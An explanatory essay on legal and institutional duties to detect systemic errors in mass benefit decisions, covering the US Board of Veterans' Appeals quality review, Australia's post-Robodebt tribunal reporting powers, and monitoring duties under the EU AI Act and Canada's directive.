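If the people harmed by a flaw cannot see it, somebody else has to look for it. Random audits and comparisons between groups can find such flaws, but agencies have reasons not to run them. The work takes skilled staff away from deciding claims, and an agency that finds a flaw may have to repay thousands of people. Some laws and official policies therefore make looking for patterns a duty. They differ in who must look, what data those people see, and whether anyone has to act on the results.

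### The management side of due process

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this entitled welfare recipients to a hearing before an agency stopped their benefits. According to *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020), the ruling was based on the premise that agencies would decide more accurately if people had the kind of procedural rights they have in court.

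The law professor Jerry Mashaw doubted that such rights were enough in programmes that decide huge numbers of claims. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), he looked instead to how agencies design, oversee and keep improving their systems, according to *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026). On this view, an agency could give every claimant a hearing and still fall short if it never checked how often its decisions were wrong.

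Mashaw's work also shaped ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, is a federal agency that recommends improvements to other agencies' procedures. It was concerned that many claimants lacked the money or help to prepare a claim properly or to appeal. It urged benefit agencies to do three connected things:

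1. Set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, and develop ways to measure them.
2. Evaluate decisions against those standards continuously.
3. Use the results to identify what needs to improve.

ACUS wanted the statistics to distinguish between types of case, types of issue and, where appropriate, individual decision makers, but it cannot compel agencies to follow its advice. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) renews the recommendation, extends it to other kinds of decision, and says that agencies without a quality assurance system "should consider" developing one. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), an essay in The Regulatory Review by the three researchers who advised ACUS, argues that appeals are not enough because, when an agency makes errors on a large scale, individual appeals leave many of them undetected.

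American courts have never fully adopted Mashaw's view. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they have decided how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard against the government's costs. Citron argues that this test works poorly for automated systems, because deciphering a program has a high fixed cost while the benefit is spread over many decisions.

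Suppose it would cost $100,000 to find out why the program in the running example refuses people on four-weekly pay, and each wrongly refused claimant loses $3,000 a year. A court that considered only one claimant's loss would find the investigation far too expensive. But 1,000 claimants together lose $3 million a year, 30 times the cost of the investigation.

Marcus and colleagues think the courts could still change course. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a father faced jail for failing to pay child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a court-appointed lawyer, but that the state had to provide other safeguards. Marcus and colleagues would build on this ruling to make courts monitor their own systems and reduce errors. They write mainly about debt, eviction and child support cases, in which a person without a lawyer often faces an organisation that has one. A judge would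 have to extend their argument to apply it to a benefits agency's software.

### Does measuring decisions undermine the hearing?

An agency that measures its decision makers may be tempted to make them all decide alike, even if this is unfair to the person whose case they are hearing. Mashaw discussed this danger in a later article, *How Much of What Quality?* (1980), about disability hearings at the US Social Security Administration, where some judges granted benefits much more often than others. He explained that a quota could remove most of the difference. The agency could, for example, require every judge to grant between 30% and 40% of claims each month. But claimants would then be competing with whoever else applied that month, although the law entitles each of them to a decision on their own condition.

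He also considered a grid that decided claims by age, education, work experience and physical capacity. This would make decisions much more consistent, but a claimant might lose for being 44 instead of 45. The agency adopted a grid but left judges many ways to depart from it.

These examples show the danger of enforcing consistency, but an agency can measure decisions without imposing a quota or a grid. A hearing settles what one person is owed. Quality assurance, as ACUS describes it, is mainly a way to find problems such as a legal test that several officials misapply, and nobody can use it to reopen an individual case. ACUS also advises agencies not to use the results to influence decisions improperly, and American law already forbids agencies to rate the job performance of administrative law judges, who hear many benefit appeals.

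This reply is more convincing for matters of judgment than for errors of calculation. Two competent judges may disagree about whether a man with chronic back pain can work, and a manager who records one of their decisions as an error is in effect deciding the case. But there is only one right way to convert a four-weekly wage to a monthly one, so an agency that corrects its program takes no discretion away from a judge.

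Mashaw also asked how much agencies should spend on accuracy. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. Raising accuracy by one percentage point would therefore seem to save $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on administration. He thought this calculation was too simple, partly because money wrongly withheld from a claimant stays with taxpayers. He argued that the harm to society depends on how badly the decision misjudges the claimant. Refusing someone who is severely disabled is much worse than misjudging a borderline case, and errors in borderline cases are harder to establish. He therefore saw some sense in the agency's policy of checking only for fairly clear errors.

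Mashaw's case for tolerating borderline errors is much weaker when they come from software. The coding flaw harms only people whose income is just under the limit, but each error is easy to establish with a payslip, and a single correction to the program would help all 1,000 people.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

A duty to measure quality achieves little if the agency can choose an easy measure. The best evidence for this comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which mostly hears appeals about disability compensation. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a court later reversed or sent back.

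The programme randomly selected between 5% and 10% of the judges' draft decisions. A team of experienced attorneys checked each selected draft, and if they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) treated this as a natural experiment. Because the selection was random, the reviewed drafts should have been about as good as the others to begin with. If the review worked, a smaller share of the reviewed decisions should have led to appeals and reversals.

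The researchers found no appreciable effect on either in data on nearly 600,000 cases. The sample was large enough to make this result meaningful. At least 30,000 cases went through review, so if 10% of decisions normally led to an appeal, a fall to 9% among the reviewed cases would have been more than five times the standard deviation expected from chance.

If judges applied what they learned from the attorneys' letters to all their cases, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved together, and comparing them would not reveal the improvement. But the letters were also supposed to correct the drafts themselves, and those corrections should have produced a difference between the two groups.

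Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. But *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that when veterans appealed decisions in which the review team had found no error, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time.

Veterans probably appealed the weaker decisions, so the share of faulty decisions among all those approved was probably below three-quarters. The appeal results still limit how accurate the decisions could have been. Suppose the team reviews 1,000 drafts, finds errors in 60 and reports an accuracy of 94%. Veterans appeal 100 of the other 940 decisions, and the court sends back 74. If the court is right, at least 134 of the drafts had a fault, so the true accuracy is at most 87%. It could be much lower, since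 the court never reviewed the 840 approved decisions that veterans did not appeal.

The difference came largely from what the Board counted as an error. Curda (2023) described a later version of the programme in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. Reviewers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and a majority of the review attorneys and their chief had to agree before they told the judge, who could decide not to correct the error. In the three years before the testimony, the court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Some of those decisions may still have been right.

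The Board's definition of error left out most of the errors a court would find, and a larger sample could not correct that. Its sampling was sound. The Board reviewed about 137 cases a month under its older procedure, which is enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about five percentage points. A year of such samples narrows the margin to about 1.5 points.

In 2002 GAO had made nearly the opposite criticism. According to its report *Veterans' Benefits*, the Board was understating its accuracy by counting formatting errors, which would never lead a court to reverse a decision. An accuracy rate can therefore be too low or too high depending on which errors an agency counts, even if the decisions stay the same.

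The Board also did not look for systematic errors. In 2002, GAO found that the Department of Veterans Affairs never assessed whether its decision makers were consistent. In 2023, GAO found that the Board still did not check whether its judges shared a misunderstanding of law or policy, and had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors. GAO recommended a study of consistency, but the Board disagreed. For most of its history, the programme was closer to case-by-case review of a random sample than to aggregate monitoring.

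Ho and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with reporting high accuracy. The Board's accuracy figures also affected its funding. David Ames, who once ran the programme and later helped study it, told SIEPR that its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

This is a serious objection to leaving the duty entirely with the agency. Ames and colleagues recommend combining internal management with pressure from the courts and oversight by the people affected. They don't reject quality assurance. Two of them, Ho and Marcus, wrote the study behind ACUS's 2021 recommendation with Ray, who had helped the Social Security Administration record the reasons for its errors and trace them to particular policies.

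### Australia's duty to report systemic issues

Australia gave part of the duty to a tribunal outside the agencies. After the inquiry into Robodebt, Parliament replaced the old appeals tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal and required its President to tell ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council about any systemic issues that arise in its cases. The same Act revived the Council, which had lost its funding before Robodebt's full launch.

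The Act does not define a systemic issue, so the tribunal's President, Kyrou, applies the three-part definition given earlier, which covers harmful issues that recur because of an agency's repeated practice. The tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year under more than 400 pieces of legislation, so the President cannot look for patterns alone. The Act makes the head of each area of the tribunal's work responsible for identifying systemic issues, and Kyrou has extended the task to all members and staff. His written protocol lists examples to report, such as an agency that regularly misapplies the law, decides too late or ignores the tribunal's orders.

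If Kyrou thinks an issue may be systemic, he first invites the head of the agency to comment. If he then issues a notice, the agency or minister has three months to tell the Council what they have done or plan to do. The Council must describe the notice and any reply in its annual report, but can choose whether to hold an inquiry. Kyrou is a member of the Council but leaves the room when it discusses his notices.

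Other reforms deal with the secrecy that helped Robodebt continue. The tribunal must now publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. A Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the President or a deputy, hears important cases. The panel's rulings usually become "guidance decisions", which most other members must consider in similar cases but do not have to follow.

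Kyrou had issued two notices by July 2026. The first, in December 2024, arose from the income apportionment dispute. It concerned whether an agency that disagrees with the tribunal's reading of a law should apply that reading to other people until a court overturns it. The Council decided not to hold an inquiry, but in June 2026 it published guidance for agencies on carrying out court and tribunal decisions.

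The second notice, in 2025, concerned tax refunds. When the government believes it has overpaid someone's family benefits, the tax office automatically uses that person's refund to reduce the debt. It does this even if the person has agreed to repay in instalments or been allowed to pause repayments. Some families were relying on the refund for basic necessities. The tax office can reverse the deduction in some circumstances, but it does not tell people this in the notices it sends them.

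An employee in the tribunal's registry noticed the pattern. Tribunal members could not easily have dealt with it by deciding an appeal, because both agencies maintain that taking the refund is not a decision the tribunal can review. The Council opened an inquiry in November 2025, and it was still under way in July 2026.

### Would these powers have stopped Robodebt?

In March 2024, before the Act took effect, Kyrou suggested that the new powers would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney ruled against income averaging. The head of the relevant area would probably have told the President about the ruling. The President could then have sent the next similar case to the new panel, compelled the department to attend and published the result. Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling the case, but the President could still have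 notified ministers and the Council.

The first part of this account is plausible. Carney had already explained the flaw, so nobody needed to discover it in the tribunal's data. Carney praises how quickly the tribunal identified the issue in the apportionment case, but he doubts that the reforms will reliably find or stop the next faulty scheme.

His main reason is that so few cases reach the tribunal. He calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebts did, and these made up about 1% of the tribunal's first-level social security cases. The tribunal's records didn't mark them as Robodebt cases, so staff at the royal commission later had to identify them by hand, looking for people who supposedly earned the same amount every fortnight. If a flaw is less obvious than income averaging, tribunal members may well miss it among thousands of other disputes.

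A recent Australian case supports this concern. Australia automatically suspends or cancels some unemployment payments when people do not meet requirements such as looking for work. From April 2022, parts of this system did not comply with the law. The department eventually paused the affected penalties, but according to Carney, the tribunal neither detected nor reported the problem. However, the new tribunal began work only in October 2024, so its President had the duty for only part of that time.

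Publication also depends on the President's judgement about which rulings matter. The tribunal finished 4,358 social security cases between October 2024 and June 2025, and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025. Second-level hearings in social security cases are no longer public.

The larger difficulty is that, although an agency must respond to a notice by reporting what it has done or plans to do, nothing guarantees that it will meet the deadline or correct the problem. The department behind Robodebt kept running the scheme while losing hundreds of cases.

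Kyrou issued the first notice about four months after the ruling that prompted it. At the same pace, a notice based on Carney's ruling would have gone out in July 2017, and the department's reply would have been due in October. The department raised 794,000 debts under Robodebt, or nearly 21,000 a month if they were spread evenly from the full launch in September 2016 to November 2019. At that rate, it would have raised about 145,000 debts between Carney's ruling and its reply. Stopping then would have spared people more than 500,000 debts, but the notice could not have forced the department to stop.

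Carney also considers a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. A court could not end such a scheme simply by declaring the method unlawful, and he doubts that the government would readily give up the savings. He favours a public right to see the code and an independent body that would oversee automated decisions and let people raise concerns about a system directly.

Australia has taken only some steps in that direction. In July 2026 the government promised to develop rules for automated decisions in federal agencies. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information to automate significant decisions, but they don't have to explain how the program works.

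### Duties in Europe, Canada and Australian finance

The European Union's AI Act places the duty mainly on the company that supplies a system. For "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, the supplier must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. An agency that uses the system must also monitor it, and must suspend it if the agency has reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. National regulators can order the supplier to correct or withdraw it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these systems until December 2027 at the latest.

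Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy rather than a statute, requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it, test its data for bias, and monitor its results for unintended outcomes. Departments need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before using a system in the highest of four impact levels.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority settles disputes between consumers and firms such as banks and insurers. It must also report systemic issues to the financial regulators. Its definition covers any issue that could affect people beyond the one who complained, so an issue raised in a single complaint can qualify.

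| Scheme | Who must look | At what data | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's tribunal | The President and the heads of each area | Cases that people bring to the tribunal | The agency or minister |
| EU AI Act | The supplier, and the organisation using the system | Performance throughout the system's life | The supplier, the user or a national regulator |
| Canada's directive | The department using the system | The system's results | The department |
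| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | The authority | Consumers' complaints | The firm, or a regulator using its own powers |

Courts can also stop a system under any of these schemes if someone sues successfully.

The tribunal and the complaints authority would find the coding flaw in the running example only if they noticed what connected a small number of cases. The EU's regulators have the strongest powers, but the AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore probably excludes a program that converts wages by a fixed formula, or one that averages income the way Robodebt did.

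Canada's directive does cover such programs, and the department would have the results of all 100,000 claims. But a general duty to monitor results doesn't require anyone to compare refusal rates by pay interval. A department that reported only its overall refusal rate would probably miss the flaw.
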